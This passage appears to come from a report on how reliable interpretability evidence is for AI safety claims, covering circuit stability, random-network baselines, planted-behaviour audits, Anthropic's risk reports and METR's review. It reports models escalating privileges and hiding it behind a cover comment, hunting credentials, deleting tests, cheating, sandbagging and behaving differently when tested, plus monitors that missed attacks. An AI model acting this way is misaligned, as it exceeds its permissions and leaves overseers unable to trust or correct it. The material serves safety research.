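The bound assumes that the errors in the two measurements are uncorrelated with each other and with the true scores. Independent errors increase each measurement's variance but, on average, don't change the covariance, so they lower the correlation. Shared errors increase the covariance too. Suppose two methods measure the same true scores, which have a variance of 1, and each method has an error variance of 3. Each then has a reliability of 0.25, and they should correlate at 0.25 if their errors are independent. If half of the error variance is shared,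 they correlate at (1 + 1.5)/4 = 0.63. Closely related methods such as EAP and EAP-IG could easily share errors, so a high correlation between them is weak evidence that either is right.

The same assumption determines which reliability to use. In the invented study, with ten datasets and one method, reliability was 0.94 if the method was treated as fixed and 0.38 if it was treated as random, so the ceilings were 0.97 and about 0.6. The lower ceiling applies to any outcome that doesn't share the method's particular errors, which should include a model's behaviour after deployment.

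Researchers sometimes use the formula in reverse to estimate what a correlation would be without noise. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* tested this in simulations based on psychological experiments. When the true correlation was 0.80, the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though no correlation can exceed 1. The correction is therefore a poor way to compensate for an unreliable circuit score.

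### Stable or unstable, right or wrong

All four combinations occur. The circuits that all three discovery algorithms recovered from Miller and colleagues' compiled transformers were both stable and correct.

A brain-imaging experiment produced a finding that was wrong and almost certainly unstable. For *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then tested whether the signal in each voxel, a small block of the image, changed while the photographs were shown. Clusters in the brain cavity and spinal column passed a threshold of p < 0.001. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass that threshold from noise alone. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for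 the number of tests, no active voxels remained. A second scan would probably have produced clusters in other places.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a toy example in which an unstable finding is correct. Two components, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. If a researcher sets everything outside the circuit to zero, either component alone reproduces the output perfectly. One run might return A and the next B, so the two results would have a Jaccard index of 0, but both runs would have correctly identified a sufficient circuit.

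More data can't determine whether A or B belongs in the circuit, because both explanations fit the data equally well, a problem called non-identifiability. A preference for small circuits can't determine it either. A different intervention can show that both components belong. When the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the full model outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both components predicts the result of every such intervention. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

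A finding that is stable but wrong is the most worrying kind for an auditor. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a common way of testing whether a network runs a particular algorithm. The researcher learns a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, then swaps in activations from another input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Most studies allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that with unrestricted maps, and under fairly weak assumptions, a researcher can match any network to any algorithm.

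In one experiment, flexible maps between network and algorithm matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for the indirect object task with 100% accuracy, even though these models cannot do the task. Other teams using equally flexible maps should get the same perfect score, and they would all be wrong to conclude that the model runs the algorithm. Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem, but the test could then miss information that the network stores non-linearly.

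### Looking for mechanisms in random networks

Repeating the scan would have exposed the salmon result, but repeating the analysis would not expose Sutter and colleagues' false match. What exposes it is the knowledge that a random network has learned nothing. *Dead Salmons* collects reports of plausible explanations for random networks from five kinds of method:

- **saliency maps**, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered
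- **probes**, which are small classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations
- sparse autoencoders
- circuit discovery
- **causal abstraction**, the matching of networks to algorithms that Sutter and colleagues examined.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature, then scored how well it could use the description to identify the words that activated the feature. In the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. But features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers.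 The score measured how easy a feature was to describe, not whether the model had learned it.

*Dead Salmons* proposes to apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network and count how often a copy scores at least as well as the original. With *B* copies,

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

Comparing a probe's result with results from 20 randomised copies of the network is enough to reach a p-value just below 0.05. In a trial with 100 randomised copies of BERT, an older language model, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they did not significantly beat probes on the randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did so only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160m, probes for the location of named places worked fairly well on the word embeddings alone, before any later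 layer processed them. Probes on the final layers still beat those on randomised layers, so the model had learned something more about location.

A trained model may contain the information even if it scores no better than randomly initialised networks, since much of the information can pass from the input through random layers. A higher score for the trained model shows only that the finding depends on training, and two incompatible circuits could both pass this test. Stricter comparisons might randomise a single block or use a partly trained copy of the model, and each tests something different.

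*Dead Salmons* treats these tests as a minimum. It recommends that researchers define what an explanation should predict, which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure error. They should then report their uncertainty and every explanation that fits.

### Testing published circuits

A circuit can also be compared with random circuits in the same trained model. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, combined this comparison with three strict tests:

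- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other on a random input. Shi and colleagues allowed the circuit to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a randomly added path, which presumably does nothing.

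They applied the tests to two circuits compiled from known programs and four that researchers had found by hand.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (small transformer) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation (small transformer) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
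| Greater-Than (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit can fail these tests without being badly wrong. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much, so a circuit that scored 0.001 below the model on every input would fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. Failing the minimality test means that the circuit has edges it doesn't need. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges and a fifth of the indirect object circuit's without much loss of faithfulness. Both circuits had still captured something real, since they were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

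Passing a test can also be misleading. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests unless the data provide significant evidence against it, so passing is easier with a small dataset. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often bad circuits pass. They found that the damage from removing a circuit can be a poor guide to its quality. For the two GPT-2 circuits, replacing only the circuit's activity with activity from another input did more damage than replacing the whole model's activity.

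Later projects have made similar checks routine. *MechRL* (2026), which trains AI agents to find circuits, checks that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour, that a random circuit of the same size is unfaithful, and that the new circuit contains the components earlier researchers identified. The last check is only as reliable as the published circuit, and Shi and colleagues found that a well-known one can contain many unnecessary edges. Lan and colleagues tried an automated checklist on an account of a toy indirect object circuit. The account passed most items, including comparison with a null baseline, but lacked evidence that the circuit would survive new starting points or different ways of breaking ties. Anani and colleagues also cite work by Hadad and colleagues that certifies a fixed circuit's faithfulness under small changes to the input.

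If a circuit outperforms random circuits, its choice of edges matters, but the researcher may still have misdescribed what those edges do. A circuit labelled "detects dangerous requests" could pass every test here while detecting rude requests instead, if the dangerous test prompts were also the rude ones.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can check a method directly if they build a model whose mechanism they already know. *MIB*, the benchmark that introduced CPR and CMD, covers four ordinary language models and one that its creators trained to perform the indirect object task with a known circuit. In that fifth model, researchers can compare the edges a method finds with the known circuit, while in the ordinary models they can measure only how faithful the method's circuits are, with randomly scored edges as a control.

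The score for that check is the AUROC, the probability that a random edge from the planted circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it. It can be high even when most of the recovered circuit is wrong. Suppose a graph the size of GPT-2 small's has 400 planted edges, and a method ranks 300 wrong edges above all of them and the rest below. The AUROC would be 0.99, but three-quarters of the top 400 edges would be wrong.

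In its circuit comparisons, *MIB* found that attribution methods, such as EAP, and methods that learn which edges to keep did best. *MIB* also tested which methods could locate a particular variable inside a model. Methods trained with labelled examples did best, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted features instead of a circuit, generating artificial activations from 3,200 known features with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four types of autoencoder to recover the features. When all the features were equally common, three types reconstructed about two-thirds of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered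 43% and the others 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

One study used real activations from Gemma-2-2B to compare fully trained autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at or near random values. For interpretability, the partly random versions scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. For editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73 and 0.72 respectively. High scores on these measures therefore do not show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

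A method that fails on a planted mechanism clearly has a problem, but one that succeeds may still fail on learned mechanisms. Korznikov and colleagues used artificial features that pointed in random directions and switched on independently, whereas features in a language model may be related to one another. A planted circuit also has a definite boundary, because someone chose its edges. Chen and colleagues found many accurate circuits in GPT-2 small, which suggests that learned behaviour may have no such boundary.

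### Predicting what the model will do

A correct explanation should help someone predict behaviour they have not yet seen, and this can be tested on natural behaviour without an answer key. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) describes such a test. An AI agent looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

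Another AI model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original conversation and a proposed edit and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was at most 15 points. Karvonen and colleagues compared predictions from the conversation alone with predictions aided by one of three tools: sparse autoencoders, models that describe activations in words, and models that answer questions about activations.

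None of the tools improved the predictions for either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The result held when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after an overnight automated search for better prompts and settings. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The verbal descriptions explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

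The same kinds of tools had helped in auditing exercises with planted, hidden behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves unusual content in a model's activations, which a tool can detect because nothing in the prompt explains it. But natural behaviour is often caused by an ordinary part of the prompt, so the tool has nothing unusual to detect. This is direct evidence that success on planted behaviour may not transfer to natural behaviour.

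Karvonen and colleagues did not test circuits. They excluded activation patching and other interventions because these come too close to running the experiment whose result the model has to predict. They acknowledge that causal questions may require access to circuits or weights. Their test also covers only behaviour whose cause someone can isolate by editing the prompt. Interpretability would be most useful where no such edit exists, such as in finding out whether a model silently suspects that it is being tested.

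Prediction does not settle whether an explanation is true either. An accurate account of a model's activations may not improve on predictions made from the conversation alone, and someone can predict well from the conversation without knowing anything about the activations. A developer who has identified a refusal circuit could still test it by predicting which rewordings will make refusals fail before trying them. The predictions would support the circuit only if they were better than those of someone who had read the same conversations but never seen the circuit.

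## What different safety claims require of interpretability evidence

A refusal circuit that passed such a test would support some safety claims much better than others. The developer might cite it to show that a safeguard exists, that nothing in the model works against the safeguard, or that refusals will remain reliable after release. These claims generalise over different things, so they fail in different ways.

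### Five kinds of claim

| Claim | What the finding must generalise over | The error that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful mechanism is present | Methods and analysts | A false alarm |
| No harmful mechanism is present | Every input that could trigger one, every form it could take, and methods | A miss |
| This part causes the behaviour, so changing it will remove the behaviour | Inputs, and the type and strength of the change | The behaviour survives, or the change causes another problem |
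| This version is safer than the last | Versions, measured in the same way | Mistaking a change in the measurement for a change in the model |
| The finding will hold in deployment | Users, tools, tasks and later training | Behaviour that appears only outside the tests |

**Presence.** One clear case is enough to show that a harmful mechanism exists, even without evidence that it would occur on other prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI developer released to a limited group of partners in April 2026, gives several examples. In one, an early version of the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it found a way to inject code that would run with higher privileges and then disable itself. A comment in the code gave an innocent reason, to keep later file comparisons clean. But features related to strategic manipulation were active while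 the model ran the cleanup commands, and an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in words, described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

The reading could still be wrong, because verbalizers sometimes invent details. Monitoring features at scale also produces false alarms by design. Anthropic flagged any training transcript in which a chosen feature's highest activation reached the top 1% for a calibration set. If that set was typical, each feature would flag about 1% of ordinary transcripts. An automated filter therefore removed groups in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction, and researchers reviewed the most worrying groups by hand.

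A **causal claim** has to hold for the change the developer plans to make. In another episode, a user asked the model to submit signed code, but the model had no signing credentials. It searched for some and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during this episode. When Anthropic weakened the feature, the model did the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the search for credentials, but by making the model refuse. In some other episodes, a moderate increase caused more misbehaviour and only a larger one caused refusals. An analyst who tried one strength could correctly report that the feature affects the behaviour, yet be wrong about what another strength would do.

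The effects of individual features also changed late in training, so the result of a causal test on one version of the model may not hold for the next.

To claim that a new model is safer than the previous version, a developer has to measure both in the same way, because a new feature dictionary, set of prompts or automated judge can produce a difference that looks like a change in the model. Even if the comparison is sound, finding a weaker mechanism for deception in the new version would show that the model had improved in one respect, but not that using it was safer. People give a more capable model harder tasks and supervise it less, which can increase the risk even if the model is better aligned. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), for example, describes Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model the company had released, but also as probably the one with the greatest alignment-related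 risk.

**Deployment.** Interpretability can help show whether a model's internal state differs between tests and real use. In simulated audits of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs in 7.6% of turns that the model recognised it was being evaluated, though it mostly did not say so. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In ordinary coding sessions inside the company, seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed such signs. Good behaviour in the audits is therefore weaker evidence about deployment than it would be if the two rates were equal. But the coding sessions were mostly routine, and the rate could be higher in real situations with more at stake.

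### Why absence is the hardest claim

To claim that a model contains no harmful mechanism, a developer has to know how often their interpretability method would find one that exists. This rate is the method's sensitivity, and agreement between runs doesn't measure it. A method that reported "nothing found" for every model would give the same result on every run, but its sensitivity would be zero.

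High repeatability can make a method worse for searching. Suppose researchers plant a hidden mechanism in each of 100 models, and two methods each find 60 of them per run. Method A finds the same 60 every time, while method B finds a new random 60. Two runs of method A agree on all 100 models, but two runs of method B agree on only about 52. After five runs, method A has found 60 mechanisms and method B has found about 99. Method B is better for this search unless its false alarms also accumulate, but an auditor who chose by repeatability would pick method A.

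Sensitivity also depends on the kind of misalignment. Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which a model pursues a harmful goal across most situations, perhaps covertly, from context-dependent misalignment, in which it behaves harmfully only under particular conditions. Coherent misalignment is generally more dangerous because the model has more chances to act and can combine small actions over time. It is also easier to find because more inputs would reveal it. A search that would probably detect coherent misalignment may therefore provide little evidence about the context-dependent kind.

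The most direct way to estimate sensitivity is to plant a problem and see whether an audit finds it. Anthropic has described five such exercises:

| Planted problem | Result |
|---|---|
| A hidden objective in Claude Haiku 3.5, with extra training to make it hard to discover | Human investigators found it |
| Ten odd behaviours that instructions produced in Claude Sonnet 3.5 | An automated audit found seven |
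| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 with subtle misalignment from realistic training | An automated audit rated all four as less aligned than the comparison models |
| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained to sabotage Anthropic, alongside two harmless models | A person working with an auditing agent found all three, with no false alarms |
| A model that put faults in code only after repeated use with the same memory file | The audit missed it |

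The Anthropic update reports that audits succeeded in every exercise before the last one. Each audit did succeed overall, but in one exercise the automated audit missed three of the ten behaviours, including a form of sandbagging (deliberately poor work) on research tasks, which is directly relevant to sabotage. In the Sonnet 4 exercise, a quick manual review also found worrying behaviour in all four comparison models, though less of it. This behaviour came from how Anthropic had trained those models, but it still makes the exercise a weaker test of whether reviewers can tell a misaligned model from an ordinary one.

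Combining the results into one detection rate would be misleading, because the exercises used different methods and mostly older, weaker models. They also tested whole audits, so they don't show how much the interpretability tools contributed or how often those tools would succeed alone.

The missed model shows why the choice of tests matters. Anthropic's deployment monitoring caught the model's harmful behaviour, and its training monitors flagged the data used to create the model. The trigger also did not occur in the company's current internal use. But Anthropic acknowledges that a new tool could introduce the trigger, for example by having the model work from the same memory file over many sessions.

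A monitor with a high average detection rate can still have a weakness like this one. The same is true of Anthropic's main monitor, which reads transcripts instead of activations. It caught 97% of attempts at a secret side task when the model reasoned at length, but approximately none of the attacks that used the best strategy found by a tester from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic considers Mythos Preview unlikely to exploit such weaknesses reliably unless someone tells it about them. The safety claim therefore depends on whether the model can find these weaknesses on its own, as well as on the monitor's average performance.

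Interpretability tools can also give conflicting evidence about whether something is absent. In one training episode, Mythos Preview deleted a test file that its changes had broken, despite an instruction not to modify test files. The verbalizer's output mentioned a grader on about 10% of tokens, while the sparse autoencoder showed no sign that the model was aware of one. Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbalizer and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the relevant feature. If so, researchers who used only the autoencoder would have missed the model's awareness of a grader. But the prompt had told the model that most of its reward came from passing tests, so the verbalizer might have added the grader as a plausible detail from the context.

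### From no interpretability to several person-weeks

Anthropic's risk reports show how quickly this kind of evidence entered safety arguments. The pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) did not use interpretability "in any significant way". Anthropic argued that the model was too unreliable to carry out complex sabotage, too poor at deception to hide it and unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Its evidence came from behavioural tests, monitoring and experience with earlier models. The company hoped interpretability would later give firmer assurance that models were not deliberately undermining their evaluations.

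By February 2026, the method had a small but definite role. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 makes four main claims:

1. Anthropic's current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous coherent goals.
2. The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals.
3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.
4. The model's limited ability to reason covertly and carry out long plans would make ambitious sabotage very difficult under existing safeguards.

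Anthropic considers none of the first three claims sufficient by itself to rule out dangerous goals. Interpretability supports claims 2 and 3. Researchers spent several person-weeks on open-ended investigation, partly by hand and partly with AI agents. Anthropic thinks it "likely, though not certain" that this work would have caught coherent misaligned goals active in many contexts, but does not expect it to catch misalignment that appears only in contexts the researchers did not study. The company gives no detection rate to support "likely". It compares interpretability with neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out deception in a person, and says its understanding of the model's internal states is too limited to establish on its own whether the model has dangerous goals.

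The researchers also used interpretability to make the behavioural tests more informative. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, so they suppressed features that could make it believe it was being tested. They ran most of the important evaluations with and without this steering.

Two months later, Anthropic reported a similar experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview in more detail. The researchers built three directions by contrasting pairs of prompts, such as an agent that recognises a test and one that doesn't. They suppressed each direction separately and compared the results with those from suppressing random directions. Suppressing any of the three moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with human misuse, so recognising a test had apparently made the model look somewhat better than it was. Deception scores rose only slightly, and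 none exceeded 4 out of 10.

This is only limited evidence that no such deception exists. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence the steering would reliably reveal misalignment that appears only when a model believes a situation is real. Earlier research by Hua and colleagues gives the technique some support, but nobody had shown that it works in these tests. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on monitored internal use, where the tasks are real. It did not apply the steering in its most realistic audits.

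| | Opus 4 pilot report, 2025 | Opus 4.6 report, February 2026 | Mythos Preview documents, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | None of significance | Open-ended investigation; steering | Autoencoder features; probes; verbalizers; emotion and persona directions; steering |
| Claims supported | None | The model has no dangerous coherent goals and could not hide them | Some misbehaviour involved awareness of breaking rules; evaluation awareness did not invalidate the tests |
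| Weight | None | One of several sources | Detailed case studies; secondary to real use in the overall risk assessment |
| Main caveat | Does not apply | Unlikely to catch narrow misalignment | Many results come from early versions |
| Repeatability | Does not apply | No figure for the investigation | Intervals for steering effects; no figure for finding the same features again |

The emotion and persona directions in the table represent concepts such as "relaxed" or "cautious". Steering the model towards relaxed and peaceful states made destructive actions more common, because it deliberated less before acting. A developer would have been wrong to assume that a calmer model would take fewer destructive actions.

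Although Anthropic sometimes fixed problems that the features had revealed, it never used feature activations directly to reward or penalise the model in training. This precaution protects the method's sensitivity. If training penalised a feature that signals deception, the model might learn to deceive without activating it, and the feature's inactivity would then be falsely reassuring.

Later comparisons between versions still depended on behaviour. The alignment summary in Anthropic's June 2026 system card describes Claude Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in behavioural tests. In August, the company raised its rating for the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The overall conclusion about risk can therefore become less favourable even as developers gain more ways to look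 inside their models.

### METR's review

METR reviewed an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 report and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible, and that the alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous coherent goals. But METR is "Uncertain" about whether the model could have hidden such goals, so it did not accept that the assessment would have found them if they existed.

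METR's main disagreement is about the assessment's sensitivity. METR thought that models could recognise many of the artificial test scenarios, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected behaviour. The assessment had also missed some less serious misbehaviour, so it might have missed other problems. In METR's own tests of long tasks, for example, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, although the procedures for the two models differed.

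METR judged the assessment too insensitive to give strong assurance about three of the eight routes to catastrophe: widespread sandbagging on safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and sabotaging government decisions. Anthropic had listed the model's lack of harmful inclinations as a strong protection against only these three routes, and had rated monitoring as weak for two of them. A missed mechanism would therefore damage the argument most on the routes where METR trusted the search least.

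METR also pointed out that Anthropic never specified how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous coherent goals. Without such a standard, the company could explain each new incident as a minor exception. Interpretability researchers would likewise need to decide in advance which features or causal effects would contradict a claim of absence.

METR does not rate the interpretability work separately, so its verdict should not count for or against those tools. It says it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could also veto publication of the review, although METR reports that the only change it made as a result was to reword one minor point.

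### What unstable circuits imply for features and probes

Almost none of the evidence in these documents consists of circuits, so an auditor can't use Mahale's flip rate for circuits in GPT-2 small to estimate how often a feature in Mythos Preview would change. A steering result can also be correct even if several circuits would explain it equally well, because the experiment measures the whole model's response to an added direction. A monitor can be useful if a feature is reliably active during misbehaviour, whether or not anyone knows which edges connect the two.

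The research on circuits does show what to check. For the Mythos Preview results, researchers chose a snapshot of the model, a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, a feature dictionary, pairs of contrasting prompts and the tokens where they read activations. They sometimes used gradients to select features that seemed causally important, as EAP does for edges. Different choices could lead to different features, as Paulo and Belrose found when they retrained large dictionaries.

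The confidence intervals in the system card measure how steering results vary across scenarios or repeated responses from the model, but not how they would vary if Anthropic retrained the autoencoder, wrote new contrast prompts or asked a second team to choose the features. Brennan's "problem of one" also applies here, because the results come from only one dictionary and one team.

The closest these documents come to a reliability check is a comparison of two methods for detecting evaluation awareness, a probe and the verbalizer. The probe was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's judgements, so Anthropic presented four examples that both methods had clearly flagged. Agreement makes a false alarm less likely in those four cases, unless both methods share an error. But the cases were selected because the methods agreed, so they can't show how often the methods agree in general.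 The finding that 7.6% of turns showed evaluation awareness relies on the verbalizer to detect unspoken awareness, and the weak correlation suggests that another method could have given a quite different percentage.

An auditor should therefore ask for different kinds of replication depending on the claim. If the claim is that a feature reveals a cover-up in one transcript, applying a second method to that transcript may be enough. A monitor needs to be tested on new transcripts, including some in which the model misbehaves without mentioning it. If a developer claims that a type of feature is absent, the most useful test is to plant the corresponding behaviour in the model, retrain the dictionary, and check whether the feature appears.

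### AuditBench and the search for hidden behaviour

*AuditBench* measures how well auditing tools find planted behaviours. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Asking a model directly about its behaviour does not reveal it. An AI agent investigates the models with different sets of tools, so researchers can compare how often it succeeds with each set.

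The agent did best with black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. The most effective ones used other AI models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. White-box tools, which examine the model's internal activity, sometimes helped, but less. Some tools performed well on their own but did not make the agent more successful. A tool may, for example, produce the right clue among many irrelevant ones, and the agent still has to recognise and test it. Developers who want to use a tool in an audit should therefore measure how well the whole investigation works with and without it.

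Auditing success also varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on synthetic documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it. Stronger training against confessing made auditing harder still. A tool's measured sensitivity can therefore depend on which models researchers use to test it.

This makes it difficult to use a benchmark result to show that a model lacks a behaviour. If an audit tool finds most behaviours that came from synthetic documents, a developer can't assume the same success rate for problems that arose by accident during ordinary training. Karvonen and colleagues' results for natural behaviour are a reason for caution. A benchmark failure is easier to interpret, because if a tool often misses planted behaviours, its failure to find anything in a new model is weak evidence that nothing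 is there.

The advantage of black-box tools also depends on the behaviour, because they can succeed only if some prompt makes the model reveal it. The model whose trigger was repeated use of one memory file would have passed any test made up of single conversations. White-box tools might help in such a case if the mechanism left a trace before the trigger appeared, but researchers would have to demonstrate this with planted examples.

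### What EU law requires

Some developers may need to explain their systems to regulators whether or not they make a safety case. The EU AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. Annex IV of the Act lists the contents. They include:

- the general logic of the system and its algorithms
- the main design choices and the reasons for them
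- the technical measures that help users interpret the system's outputs
- the testing procedures, and the metrics used for accuracy and robustness
- the system's capabilities, limitations and foreseeable unintended outcomes.

None of these items requires an account of individual components, such as a circuit or a feature dictionary. A developer could describe the general logic in terms of the system's inputs, training objective and architecture, and support claims about its performance with behavioural tests. Mahale's program turned circuits into statements suitable for this kind of document, but developers can produce such statements in other ways.

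Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems has a legal or similarly significant effect on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A bank, for instance, might have to tell a rejected loan applicant how it used a credit score and which facts mattered most. Article 86 does not require the bank to find a circuit in the model that produced the score, and the bank may have no access to the model's internals if it bought the model from another company.

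General-purpose models such as Claude have their own documentation list in Annex XI, which includes architecture, training and, for the models with the greatest potential impact, evaluations and adversarial testing. That list does not require a description of the model's circuits either. The European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and EU lawmakers took it up in 2026. It delays the duties for high-risk systems and simplifies documentation for more small companies, but it does not add a duty to explain a model's internal mechanism.

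A developer who chooses to include a circuit takes on a legal risk, because the Act allows fines for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request. A developer reporting the 400 refusal edges would therefore be safer calling them one sufficient circuit and stating the method, inputs and tests used to identify it.

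## How high the reliability bar should be

The developer can accurately call the 400 refusal edges "one sufficient circuit", but an auditor still has to decide whether the evidence is reliable enough to act on. Researchers have proposed several numerical thresholds for this, but they use different scales, and developers can meet most of them without improving their evidence.

### The proposals

Méloux and colleagues suggest resampling the dataset at least 100 times, finding a circuit in each sample, and calling the circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index between pairs is above 0.8. Researchers could still publish a circuit that falls short, but with a caveat about its structure. Bootstrap resampling is routine in other sciences and gives readers a measure of uncertainty. The 0.8 threshold isn't derived from a theory or a decision, and they call it tentative. The main weakness is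 that the bootstrap varies only the data, so a circuit could pass even if every other discovery method gave different edges. The index also counts all edges equally, so a circuit with a stable core that accounts for most of its effect could fail because its minor edges keep changing.

Mahale's rule applies to the statement a developer files with a regulator, not to the circuit's edges. The developer lists the defensible options for each analytic choice, with a citation for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. The evidence is fit to file at tolerance α if the most common statement has a share of at least 1 − α. Mahale fixed tolerances of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 in advance, so even the loosest required a share of at least 0.80. The most common statement had a share of 0.41, and the best of six versions of the statement reached only 0.73.

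This rule spares regulators from deciding which analytic choices are right. But the developer writes the list of options, and each one counts equally. The rule also has a loophole, because it uses the share of specifications that support the most common statement, even if the developer files a different one. If 95% of specifications pointed to late layers, a developer could file "early layers" and still pass. Using the share that supports the filed statement would close it.

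Lan and colleagues prefer guidelines that researchers keep revising, and give two examples. One is the automated checklist mentioned earlier, in which a language model marks ten items as met or unmet. The other grades circuits from A to E by how close they come to having no unnecessary parts, with cut-offs from 0.95 down to 0.60 that they do not justify. A checklist can cover causal tests and null baselines as well as repeatability, but its total score can hide an important gap. The toy circuit account met eight of the ten items, but the two it failed concerned repeatability.

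Lan and colleagues also describe an invented medical audit in which researchers claim to have found the components a model uses to flag possible heart attacks. The auditors approve the corrupted prompts and the baselines, then reproduce the main results with new prompts and seeds. But the study measured success by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors use the logit difference instead, several components that looked important have little effect or a negative one. This one failed check leaves the central claim unsupported, even though the main results were reproduced. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a "false sense of rigor".

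Psychometrics has the oldest numbers, and researchers often misquote them. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, traced the popular rule that a reliability of 0.70 is acceptable to a 1978 textbook by Jum Nunnally. The book actually sets different standards for different uses:

- 0.70 or higher in the early stages of research, where modest reliability saves time
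- 0.80 in basic research, which looks at correlations and at differences between group averages
- at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95, when important decisions depend on a person's exact score.

Between 2000 and 2004, 40 articles in 11 journals cited Nunnally for the 0.70 cut-off. Only four were about early research or developing a new scale, while 26 reported basic or applied research, for which Nunnally's book sets a higher standard. Lance and colleagues traced another common 0.70 cut-off, for agreement within groups, partly to a telephone call. The tentative 0.8 for circuits could become a fixed rule in the same way.

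Nunnally's distinction between comparing groups and making decisions about individuals also applies to circuits. A reliability of 0.80 may be enough to compare discovery methods across many tasks, because errors partly cancel out in the averages. An audit of one model is more like a decision about one person, so it needs higher reliability.

### What 0.8 means on each scale

| Measure | Meaning of 0.8 |
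|---|---|
| Average Jaccard index | Two circuits of equal size share about 89% of their edges |
| Modal share | 80% of specifications lead to the same statement |
| Generalizability coefficient | 80% of the variance in scores comes from real differences |
| Lan and colleagues' minimality score | The circuit is fairly close to having no unnecessary parts |

The last of these doesn't measure reliability, since a circuit can have no unnecessary edges in any run and still change from one run to the next.

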